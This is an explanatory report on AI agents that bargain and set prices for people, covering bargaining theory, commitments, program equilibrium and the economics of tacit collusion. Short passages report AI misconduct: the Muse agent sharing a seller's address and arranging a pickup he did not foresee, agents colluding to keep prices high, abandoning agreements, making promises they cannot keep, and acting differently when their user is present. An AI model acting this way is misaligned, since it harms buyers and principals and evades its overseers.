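# AI agents that negotiate for people: bargaining, collusion and settlement at machine speed

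## What AI representatives are, and what bargaining, collusion and settlement mean

An AI agent that negotiates for people is a program that can search a market, make and answer offers, and close a deal without asking its owner at every step. Shoppers use such agents to buy from online stores, some large firms use them to haggle with suppliers, and sellers have long used simpler software to set prices. The other party may also be a program. Research on these agents draws on bargaining theory, the economics of cartels, and experience with automated financial markets.

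An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. An *AI representative* is an AI agent that a principal has authorised to negotiate, set prices or make deals. Most AI representatives now run on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read, write and act on instructions, so a principal can brief its representative in ordinary sentences.

### One deal, from the instructions to the payment

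Suppose the owner of a used bicycle tells an AI representative to sell it for at least $40, to a buyer who can collect it by Sunday. Someone else is willing to pay up to $70 for a bicycle. That person's agent searches the listings, asks about the frame size and offers $45. The seller's agent asks for $66. The buyer's agent then offers $52, the seller's agent comes down to $60, and they agree on $56. The buyer's agent pays, and the seller's agent sends the address.

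The $40 and the $70 are *reservation prices*, the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. The $30 difference between them is the *surplus*, the total gain from a deal, and bargaining decides how it is split. At $56, the seller gains $16 and the buyer $14. At $69, the seller gains $29 and the buyer $1, and both still do better than with no deal. A positive surplus therefore makes a deal worthwhile, but the price could be anywhere between $40 and $70.

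The range of acceptable prices depends on what each side gets if they fail to agree, which economists call the *disagreement point*. Here both sides would gain zero. If the buyer's agent finds an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $60, the buyer can gain $10 by walking away and will no longer accept a price above $60, so the seller loses the top third of the range. The deal also depends on each side's patience, which is measured by the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains if the payoff comes one round later, so a more patient party has a discount factor closer to 1. If a round lasts a day and the seller's discount factor is 0.9, a gain of $16 tomorrow is worth $14.40 today. A seller who is moving house on Monday has a low discount factor and good reason to accept less now.

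*Settlement* is the step that makes a deal binding and carries it out, by payment, delivery or entry in a record. Someone buying a bicycle in person can test the brakes before paying. If agents handle the sale, they can agree and pay within seconds at night, and the buyer might not learn until morning that the $56 bicycle has no rear brake.

A similar case occurred in September 2026, when Matt Robb, a seller on Facebook Marketplace, gave a listing to Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched a few days earlier. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed to a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Meta began an investigation. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission Robb had already given. If Robb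 had given permission, the problem was that he did not foresee what his instructions would lead to, and a more obedient agent would have done the same. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, took the case as a warning about how much access to private information people give such agents.

An agreement that an agent makes within its authority binds its principal. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) finds this principle in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where an actor who makes a covenant by authority binds the "author" behind him. The timing of the principal's review therefore matters a lot. OpenAI's Wallet lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets beforehand (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Walmart's planned Agent Gateway combines spending limits with approval of orders and a way to revoke an agent's access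 (Radar Digital, *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI*). eBay goes further and prohibits agents that place orders without human review (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*). These controls catch different mistakes, since a $70 spending limit would stop a $75 purchase but wouldn't prevent the mistake with the brake.

### Two sellers who will not go below $65

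Suppose a second seller has an identical bicycle and the same reservation price of $40, and the buyer takes whichever is cheaper. If one seller asks $60, the other does best by asking $59, and so on down to about $40, where neither can gain by cutting further. This is the *competitive benchmark*, the price or profit to expect when each seller does its best in a single round, taking the others' prices as given. It need not equal the seller's cost. If one bicycle had better tyres, some buyers would pay extra for it and the benchmark would be somewhat higher.

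Suppose instead that both sellers' agents refuse to go below $65. The buyer, who could have paid about $40, pays $65, and one of the sellers earns $25 above the reservation price. Economists measure the damage by the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. A single owner of both bicycles would charge this buyer the full $70 and earn $30. The competitive profit is zero, so the profit gain at a price of $65 is 25/30, or about 0.83.

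The price alone does not show that the sellers colluded. If a shop started to pay $62 for any such bicycle, both reservation prices would rise to $62, and so would the benchmark. A price of $65 would then be high but nearly competitive. A *supracompetitive price* is a price above the competitive benchmark, whatever its cause, and the cause can be clumsy pricing. Baronchelli describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs, in April 2011, each tracked the other's price for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the listing climb to $23,698,655.93.

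*Tacit collusion* means that sellers keep prices up without communicating, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. This works only if the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose two dealers each list a similar bicycle every week. If both charge $65, each has an even chance of the sale and earns an average of $12.50 a week. If one dealer's agent cuts its price to $64, that dealer earns $24 this week for certain, a gain of $11.50. But if the rival's agent responds by selling at $40, which leaves no profit, for even one week, the first dealer loses the $12.50 it would have earned that week, which is more than it gained. Software can be said to "expect" punishment in this sense if its pricing rule, written or learned, takes the rival's reaction into account.

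In *explicit collusion*, sellers communicate and agree to keep prices up. For example, one dealer's agent messages the other to propose a floor of $65, and the other accepts. The buyer pays $65 with or without such an agreement, but the difference can decide a case in competition law, which depends heavily on what counts as an agreement.

Agents can also cooperate without harming anyone. Suppose the bicycle's seller has a spare lock worth $2 to him and $10 to the buyer. If their agents add the lock to the deal, the surplus grows by $8 and no outsider loses anything. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems deal with one another, notes that collusion usually refers to secretive cooperation at another party's expense, but uses the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. That would include a buyer's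 agent and a seller's agent together steering their principals towards a delivery service that neither principal needed.

### What changes when software does the dealing

People haggled and fixed prices long before computers, and none of the definitions above requires one. The first thing software changes is scale. A human buyer might write to three sellers in an evening, while an agent can open talks with every seller and keep them all waiting. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Although each booking is harmless by itself, together they harm the restaurants.

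Sellers have less reason to cut prices when rivals can match them quickly. A dealer who drops his price to $64 on Saturday morning may get all the weekend's buyers if his rival checks prices only on Mondays. If the rival's software matches the new price within seconds, the cut brings in almost no extra buyers.

Developers can copy a trained model easily and cheaply, so the buyer's agent and the seller's agent, or the agents of two competing sellers, may well run on the same one. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from one base model may find it easier to reason about one another. They also point out that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, without any messages between them. For example, two copies of a model, each asked separately for a sensible price, might both answer $65. The copies haven't communicated and no threat of punishment is holding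 the price up, so neither definition of collusion fits, but the buyer still pays $65. Hammond and colleagues also argue that the line between tacit and explicit collusion may blur when agents communicate in forms very unlike human speech.

Finally, agents leave records that a chat in a driveway does not. Robb, for example, could post screenshots of what Muse had arranged. An investigator can search thousands of such exchanges for a proposal to hold prices, but that search is of little use against tacit collusion, which needs no proposal.

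Baronchelli sees a problem of authority when thousands of agents deal with one another. Although a principal authorised each bargain, the agents may converge on going prices and standard terms that no principal authorised.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. For example, two agents working for the same buyer might each buy a bicycle when the buyer wanted only one. In one of their demonstrations, two versions of GPT-3.5, an early LLM, were trained to make way for emergency vehicles, one by American driving conventions and the other by Indian ones. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

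*Conflict*, in their broad sense, is any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. If the bicycle goes unsold because both agents hold out, the outcome is conflict because $30 of surplus is lost. A sale at $69 is lopsided but is not conflict, because any price better for the buyer would be worse for the seller. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents that should not have cooperated, as with the two sellers at $65.

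The grouping is useful because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing an aim that clashes with the common interest. Making each agent loyal to its principal does not prevent collusion, since both sellers' agents serve their principals very well at $65.

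### From hand-written strategies to language models

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) traces automated negotiation to the 1990s, when computer scientists began to treat programs as self-interested parties. In 1994 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin classified the kinds of problem such programs might negotiate over. Sarit Kraus and colleagues studied the effect of deadlines. In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings introduced formulas that calculate the next offer from the time left and the other side's behaviour. A simple agent of this type might open at $45 for the bicycle and raise its offer by $2.50 a round, reaching its limit of $70 after ten rounds.

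The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later let researchers compare strategies by playing them against each other. Its entrants were hand-coded, and a program built for one format of offers could do little outside it. LLMs removed much of that restriction. From 2023 researchers tested them in negotiation games in ordinary language, and by December 2025 Anthropic could run Project Deal, a trial market in which its Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Researchers also still hold competitions. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes one, led by researchers at MIT Sloan, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

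Common technical standards arrived in the same years. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data, in November 2024. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent, which lets one agent find another, delegate work to it and negotiate with it. Albayaydh and Zhao count over 150 organisations that have adopted Agent2Agent. They stress that neither standard guarantees that the resulting deal is efficient or leaves both principals better off.

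### What is in use in late 2026

Pricing software has the longest record. Hammond and colleagues date its widespread adoption at German petrol stations to 2017. The programs there adjust prices using past prices, competitors' prices and the weather. In early 2025, most such software was still simple compared with the leading AI models.

The evidence is thinner for negotiation between firms. PYMNTS, a trade outlet, reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale for supplier contracts with binding terms.

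Shopping agents are easier to count, and they are still rare. More than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Agent use is growing fast from a very low base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention firm's own merchant network, put agents' orders from 26 to 30 November at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Muse, about two months old, placed 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November, ahead of xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported in October that the security company Cheq had also recorded a hundredfold surge in agent traffic, though that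 figure counts visits rather than purchases.

Few of these orders probably involved haggling. About 80% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week of 23 November went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills a cart and pays as a person would, and the rest used payment protocols built for agents. In both cases the store normally sets the price. The agents' competence is also limited. In a test Wahba describes, Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Just 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

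Some online retailers admit AI agents, while others, including Amazon, have blocked them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). eBay also blocked Muse in November, so a user who had relied on it for a daily digest of watches could no longer get the listings.

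## Bargaining theory: what two representatives can be expected to agree

Any price between $40 and $70 leaves both the seller and the buyer of the used bicycle better off. For years economists thought that the price within that range depended on bargaining ability, about which they had little to say. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, attributes this view even to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. John Nash in 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982 each showed how to derive a single price from facts about the two sides.

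### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He described each possible deal by how much each side gains over the disagreement point, and looked for a rule that would pick one deal from any set of them. The rule had to meet four conditions. It must not pick a deal if another deal is better for both sides. If the two sides' positions mirror each other, they must gain equally. Removing deals that the rule did not pick must not change its choice, so a ban on prices above $65 should make no difference to people who were going to settle at $55. The choice must also not depend on the scale used to measure each side's satisfaction.

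Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. For the bicycle, the product at a price p is (p − 40) × (70 − p). It is 29 at $69 and 224 at $56, and it peaks at 225 at $55, where each side gains $15.

The gains are equal here because the sides can adjust the price in money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can only barter. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack only 5. If they could also pay each other, and a unit of money was worth the same to both, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack, and each would gain 9.

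Attitudes to risk also affect the price. Suppose the buyer is so anxious about losing the bicycle that a gain is worth only its square root to him. The product is then (p − 40) × √(70 − p), which peaks at $60, so his caution costs him $5.

### Alternating offers

Nash left out how the two sides reach their deal, and Rubinstein modelled that process. The sides take turns proposing a split. If one side refuses, it makes the next proposal, but the delay makes any deal worth less. There is no last round, and past offers bind no one. Rubinstein also ruled out empty threats, so a side cannot gain by threatening to refuse an offer that it would do better to accept.

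Count the surplus as 1. Let δ1 be the discount factor of the side that proposes first and δ2 that of the other side. Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. Side 2 can always refuse and get y a round later, which is worth δ2y now. Side 1 must offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so

1 − x = δ2y

The same reasoning applies when side 2 proposes:

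1 − y = δ1x

Substituting y = 1 − δ1x into the equation for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other result is possible. Let m be the lowest share that side 1 could end up with as proposer. When side 2 proposes, it can keep at most 1 − δ1m, because side 1 would refuse any share below δ1m. Side 1 can therefore secure 1 − δ2(1 − δ1m) as proposer, so m is at least that large. Rearranging gives m ≥ (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2). The same argument shows that side 1's highest possible share is at most this amount. The lowest and highest shares are therefore equal, and the two sides agree in the first round.

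Suppose a round lasts a day, the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8. A seller who proposes first gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4% of the surplus, and the bicycle sells for $61.43. If the buyer proposes first, the seller gets 64.3% and the price is $59.29, so proposing first is worth $2.14 to either side.

If AI representatives exchange offers ten times as fast, while each principal still discounts a day's delay at the same rate, the discount factors per round rise to about 0.990 and 0.978. The seller gets about 68.3% when proposing first and 67.6% when proposing second, a difference of 21 cents. As the rounds get shorter still, both figures approach 67.9%. Faster rounds therefore shrink the advantage of proposing first toward zero, but the more patient side still gets the larger share. If both principals were equally patient, the price would approach $55, as in Nash's solution.

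At machine speed, however, the smallest unit of money matters. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (1990) proves that if a surplus can be divided in only finitely many ways, any division can be an equilibrium once offers follow each other fast enough. If both sides expect a certain price and one is offered a cent worse, that side does better to refuse and wait when a round's delay costs it less than a cent, so the expected price holds. For a $30 surplus divided in whole cents between two principals with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the delay costs less than a cent when rounds are shorter than about four and a half minutes, and AI agents can reply within seconds.

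Binmore and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since people usually gauge their own impatience more coarsely than they count money. But a program that stores its discount factor to fifteen decimal places and pays in cents represents impatience more finely than money. Smaller units of money would help, because for a given discount rate all the equilibria converge on Rubinstein's split as the unit shrinks.

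### Patience in software that bears no waiting cost

A person who haggles all evening loses the evening, but a program loses nothing by waiting, so its discount factor has to come from its principal's situation. A seller who is moving house on Monday is impatient, but her agent will bargain as if she were not unless she tells it about the move. An instruction to sell by Sunday gives the agent a deadline but doesn't tell it whether selling on Thursday is better than selling on Saturday.

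Waiting also risks losing the deal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied bargainers who do not mind delay but face this risk from some outside event. This model seems more natural for software, since the seller may withdraw the listing or a store may block the agent. The mathematics hardly changes. If each refusal carries a 1% chance of breakdown, 0.99 replaces the discount factor. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the split approaches Nash's solution.

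When delay and breakdown both matter, the advantage of being more patient depends on their relative importance. With no risk of breakdown, the seller gets 67.9% of the surplus in the limit of fast rounds. If breakdowns occur at an average rate of one a day and leave both sides with nothing, her share is about 52.5% under the formula given by Binmore and colleagues. Her share is closer to half because both sides face the same risk, and that risk is large relative to the difference in their patience.

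A third possible cost is the fee for running the agent. Rubinstein also worked out the case in which each round costs a fixed sum. If the seller's agent costs one cent a round and the buyer's costs two, the seller gets the whole $30 when she proposes first and all but a cent of it when she proposes second. If both pay the same fee, as two customers of one AI company might, many splits are possible, some only after a costly delay. A cent's worth of computing seems unlikely to decide the price of a bicycle, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the form that the cost of waiting takes.

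Bargainers also find it harder to show strength when waiting is free. In models where one side does not know how patient the other is, refusing an offer can signal patience if an impatient bargainer would lose too much by doing the same. An agent's willingness to exchange two hundred offers overnight signals very little, because any principal can have that done for almost nothing.

### Other sellers and other buyers

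If the buyer could gain $10 by buying the other bicycle for $60, and that gain becomes the buyer's disagreement point, Nash's solution lowers the price from $55 to $50. In the alternating-offers model with equally patient sides and fast rounds, the price stays at $55. The buyer already gains $15 at that price, so a threat to leave for a $10 gain is not credible. The other bicycle affects the price only if it costs less than $55, in which case the seller matches its price. Binmore and colleagues warn that economists often use the alternative offer as the disagreement point without checking which model fits.

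The result depends on a side being able to leave only after it has heard and refused an offer. Shaked studied what he called "high tech" markets, where binding deals are made quickly over the telephone and a side can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. In these markets, the threat "this is my last offer" may or may not be credible, and the model has several equilibria. Agents that can close a conversation at any moment are in much the same position.

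The price also depends on who hears each offer and when they can respond. Suppose a second buyer would pay up to $60 for the seller's bicycle. If the seller's agent talks to one buyer at a time, and can switch only on its turn to make an offer, the $70 buyer pays about $55, the same as without a rival. If both buyers hear every offer and can answer together, the price rises to about $60. An agent that keeps many conversations open can move its principal from the first arrangement toward the second.

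### When each side hides its reservation price

In the models of Nash and Rubinstein, each side knows what the other stands to gain, but normally the seller does not know that the buyer would pay $70. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the two values are independent and could fall anywhere within ranges that overlap, no bargaining procedure can produce a deal every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They assumed that neither side will take part if it expects to lose, that both will misstate their values when they gain by it, and that no outsider puts in money.

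The difficulty is that both sides must be rewarded for honesty. A buyer who would pay $70 can pretend that his limit is $55, so a procedure that induces him to be honest must leave him at least as well off as lying would. The seller needs a similar reward for not overstating the lowest price she would accept. On average, the two rewards add up to more than the surplus from the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked through the case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile deal took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero. For all those deals to happen, an outsider would have to contribute an average of 1/6 per pair, equal to the entire gain.

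Without that money, the best the two can do is a simple auction that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the linear equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value w bids 2w/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if w exceeds v by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, though these are the ones with the least to gain.

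With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the seller who would take $40 asks for $51.67. The buyer who would pay $70 bids $55, and they trade at $53.33. A buyer who would pay $60 bids only $48.33 and doesn't get the bicycle, although a deal would have created $20 of surplus.

Better agents do not remove this loss while the values stay private. The proof covers every set of bargaining rules, because a coordinator who heard both values in confidence could reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any game. The loss arises because the principals have reasons to conceal their values, and a more skilful agent will conceal them better.

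A neutral go-between faces the same limit on price. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) proposes a model that draws out the interests of both sides and represents neither. It could well discover that the buyer wants the seller's spare lock, a kind of gain that a theorem about one object doesn't cover. But the buyer still has reason to tell the go-between that $55 is his limit. A go-between that works for its own profit makes the outcome worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the most profitable broker allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which halves the possible gains.

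The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile deal. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) dropped the assumption that each side values money separately from the object, and found that efficient trade is then often possible. Even when a fixed price misses some worthwhile deals, McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that it can preserve at least half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 75% of the gains, while the best bargaining procedure captures 84%.

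The theorem also does not apply when an agent cannot keep its principal's limit secret. If the buyer's agent reveals the $70 limit and the seller can make a final offer, every worthwhile deal goes through, but the seller takes nearly all the surplus. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that developers train language models to be helpful and candid, so an agent may answer frankly when a seller asks how flexible the buyer is. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, estimates how much the user loses when the agent discloses a reservation price.

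### Binding a representative's hands

Thomas Schelling argued in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose the seller instructs her agent to refuse anything below $65 and cannot change the instruction afterwards. If the buyer's agent learns of this in time, it does best to pay $65, because a gain of $5 is better than no bicycle. The seller then gains $25 instead of $15.

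The threat works only if the buyer's side knows about the instruction. Otherwise, the buyer's agent may offer $55, get a refusal and go elsewhere, and the seller loses a $15 gain. The instruction must also be permanent. If the seller can change it with one message, the buyer can hold at $55 and suggest that the agent ask its owner again. Schelling stressed how hard it is to make such commitments in real life, which is why Rubinstein's model leaves them out.

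Software may make commitments easier. A human representative can consult the principal or take pity on the other side, but a developer can write a program that does neither. Hammond and colleagues observe that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, and that this gives principals a reason to hand over more control. Requiring human review of each deal protects the principal from a bad bargain, but it also weakens the agent's commitment by giving the other side someone to appeal to.

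Both principals can reason as Schelling did. If the seller's agent cannot go below $65 and the buyer's cannot go above $45, there is no deal and the $30 is lost. Suppose each principal must choose between firm and flexible instructions without seeing the other's choice. Two flexible agents agree on $55, and a firm agent gets its price from a flexible one. This is the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. In two of the equilibria, one side is firm and the other gives way. In a third, both principals choose at random, giving firm instructions two-thirds of the time, and the bicycle goes unsold in four cases out of nine.

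An owner who commits first, and makes sure the other side knows it, avoids the gamble. This creates what Hammond and colleagues, borrowing a term from Daniel Kokotajlo, call a *commitment race*. Each side hurries to bind itself before the other does, and so knows less about what it is committing to. They warn that in a network of agents a few such commitments could set off many others. Their example of a mistaken commitment is the "Endless Shrimp" offer from the restaurant chain Red Lobster, which some have blamed for the chain's bankruptcy.

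Vincent Crawford studied bargainers who announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Binmore and colleagues report his finding that the sides can end in impasse, and that a larger loss from backing down doesn't necessarily make this less likely.

Commitments can also help both sides. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, such as a refusal to go below $65, from conditional ones, which depend on what the other side does. A conditional commitment can be a promise, such as the seller's promise to hand over the bicycle if the buyer pays. To rely on that promise, the buyer needs some way to check that the seller's agent will keep it.

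### Agents that can read each other's code

Suppose the two agents have agreed on $55 and must send the money and the bicycle at the same moment, with no court or payment service to help. If both keep the agreement, each principal gains $15. A seller who takes the money and keeps the bicycle gains $55, and a buyer who gets the bicycle without paying gains $70. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, so both cheat and gain nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a mere promise does not solve it.

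In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered what happens if each principal submits a program that can read the other principal's program before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither principal could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest useful program, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. When both principals submit it, both perform and gain $15. If one principal switches to any other program, the other principal's CliqueBot cheats, and the one who switched can gain nothing.

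CliqueBot is brittle because changing one character in the code ends the cooperation. Another program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats if it doesn't, so no opponent can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proof is long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on proving what the other will do.

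These results require full access to the other program. The buyer's agent will rarely see the seller's instructions, let alone the weights of the model that runs on them. At most, it may be able to ask questions or learn that both agents run on the same base model. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to such partial knowledge. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs multiplied at the expense of others. They are concerned about agents that ought not to cooperate. Two sellers, for example, could use the same transparency to keep prices high.

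Code is hard to analyse even when it is available. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's source code. Analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In the paper, language models instead read strategies written in ordinary prose. A seller could publish a sentence such as "I deliver if the buyer's policy is to pay", but the buyer would still have to trust that the seller's agent follows it.

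Even perfect transparency would not determine the price. In many such settings, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. For the bicycle, that means any price from $40 to $70.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two principals who fear that their firm instructions will clash might agree beforehand to trade at $55. But a seller who thinks the buyer will give way expects to get $65 and has no reason to sign, and the buyer may be just as confident of paying $45. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, because each gains by claiming to expect a more favorable price.

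Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this in 2022. In a *safe Pareto improvement*, the players commit to replacing their game with one that has the same strategic structure but gives everyone more in each corresponding outcome. They do not need to agree on how anyone would have played the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players pay each other as part of this commitment.

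Their method applies to the bicycle and the spare lock, which is worth $2 to the seller and $10 to the buyer. The seller would never give the lock away, so the original game does not include it. The two principals now commit to a new procedure. Their agents still declare themselves firm or flexible, but the declarations lead to different deals, most of which include the lock. Each cell of the table shows the seller's gain and then the buyer's, in dollars, with the original game before the arrow and the new one after it.

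| | Buyer firm | Buyer flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller firm** | 0, 0 → 7, 7 | 25, 5 → 27, 11 |
| **Seller flexible** | 5, 25 → 11, 27 | 15, 15 → 19, 19 |

The bicycle and lock together sell for $69 if the seller is firm and the buyer flexible, $53 if the roles are reversed, and $61 if both are flexible. Two firm agents draw lots, with a 7 in 19 chance of a sale at $61 and otherwise no deal, so each gains $7 on average. Every new gain is $7 plus 0.8 times the old gain. Each side's incentives to be firm or flexible therefore stay in the same proportion, and a seller who was confident of getting her way should expect to gain $27 instead of $25.

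Without the $8 that the lock adds, the deals at $45, $55 and $65 already share out the entire surplus, so neither principal can gain more unless the other gains less. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can sometimes supply the missing value. The players sell it a contract whose payout depends on how their game ends, much like insurance. Under mild assumptions, this makes an improvement possible in almost any game that is not purely a contest over a fixed total.

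*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the idea into the agents' code. A program adds a renegotiation step to its ordinary strategy, and the step takes effect only if the other program has one too and their ordinary strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome. An agent could then stay firm against opponents without the step and still avoid losing the whole surplus against those with it.

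All of this assumes that people play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is reasonable for an ideally rational player, but a language model works from the words of its instructions, so it might well be firm when the alternative to agreement is "no deal" and flexible when the alternative is "draw lots".

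### Where language models depart from the theory

Bargaining models assume fully specified preferences. A principal who writes "at least $40, by Sunday" gives a reservation price and a deadline, but not a discount factor or an attitude to risk. The LLM fills in the rest from its training, so the agreed price may partly reflect the LLM's habits rather than the principal's situation.

We also cannot assume that an agent will choose the best available strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always best. One model bid its exact value every time, but the other did so in only 3.3% of trials.

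Agents' commitments are weaker still. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) calls it agreement abandonment when a model announces what it will do and then does something else without warning. *Empty Commitments* (2026) covers promises that an agent could never have kept, such as an offer to email a summary when it has no email tool, and promises about other people's actions. An agent that assures a buyer "the owner will hold it for you until Friday" has not bound the owner unless it had the authority to. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents negotiate differently when their user is present.

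For these reasons, some researchers now use the theory to evaluate bargaining instead of to predict it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how LLM agents bargain in supply chains with the equilibrium for parties who have private information. The comparison shows whether an agent wins a larger share for its principal, gives surplus away, or destroys surplus by holding out too long.

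## Theory of collusion: when fast-reacting sellers can hold prices up

The two dealers who list similar bicycles every week each earn an average of $12.50 while both ask $65, and either could earn $24 once by asking $64. Whether a dealer gains from cutting the price depends on how and how soon the other reacts, and on how much the first dealer values later earnings.

### The basic condition

Suppose each dealer's pricing program follows a simple rule. It asks $65 for as long as the other does, and if the other ever asks less, it sells at $40 from then on. Let πC be a dealer's profit per round while both keep the price up, πD its profit in the round when it undercuts, and πP its profit per round during the punishment. With a discount factor of δ, earning πC in every round is worth πC(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals πC/(1 − δ). A dealer who undercuts gets πD once and πP in every later round.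 Keeping the price up is at least as good if

πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for collusion:

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πP)

For the two dealers, this is (24 − 12.50)/(24 − 0), or about 0.48. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor for one week is about 0.998, so neither dealer will undercut. The threat is credible because $40 is the competitive benchmark. Once one dealer sells at $40, the other cannot profit by charging any other price, so it loses nothing by matching.

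Even a single week of punishment at $40 deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least 11.50/12.50, or 0.92, and 0.998 is well above that.

With more sellers, each has more to gain by undercutting. Suppose n identical sellers offer the same good and share a total profit of Π equally. One who undercuts by a hair takes nearly all of Π for a round, and the punishment leaves everyone with nothing. Putting Π/n, Π and 0 into the condition gives

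δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and ten need at least 0.9. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) list the number of competitors first among the factors that affect collusion.

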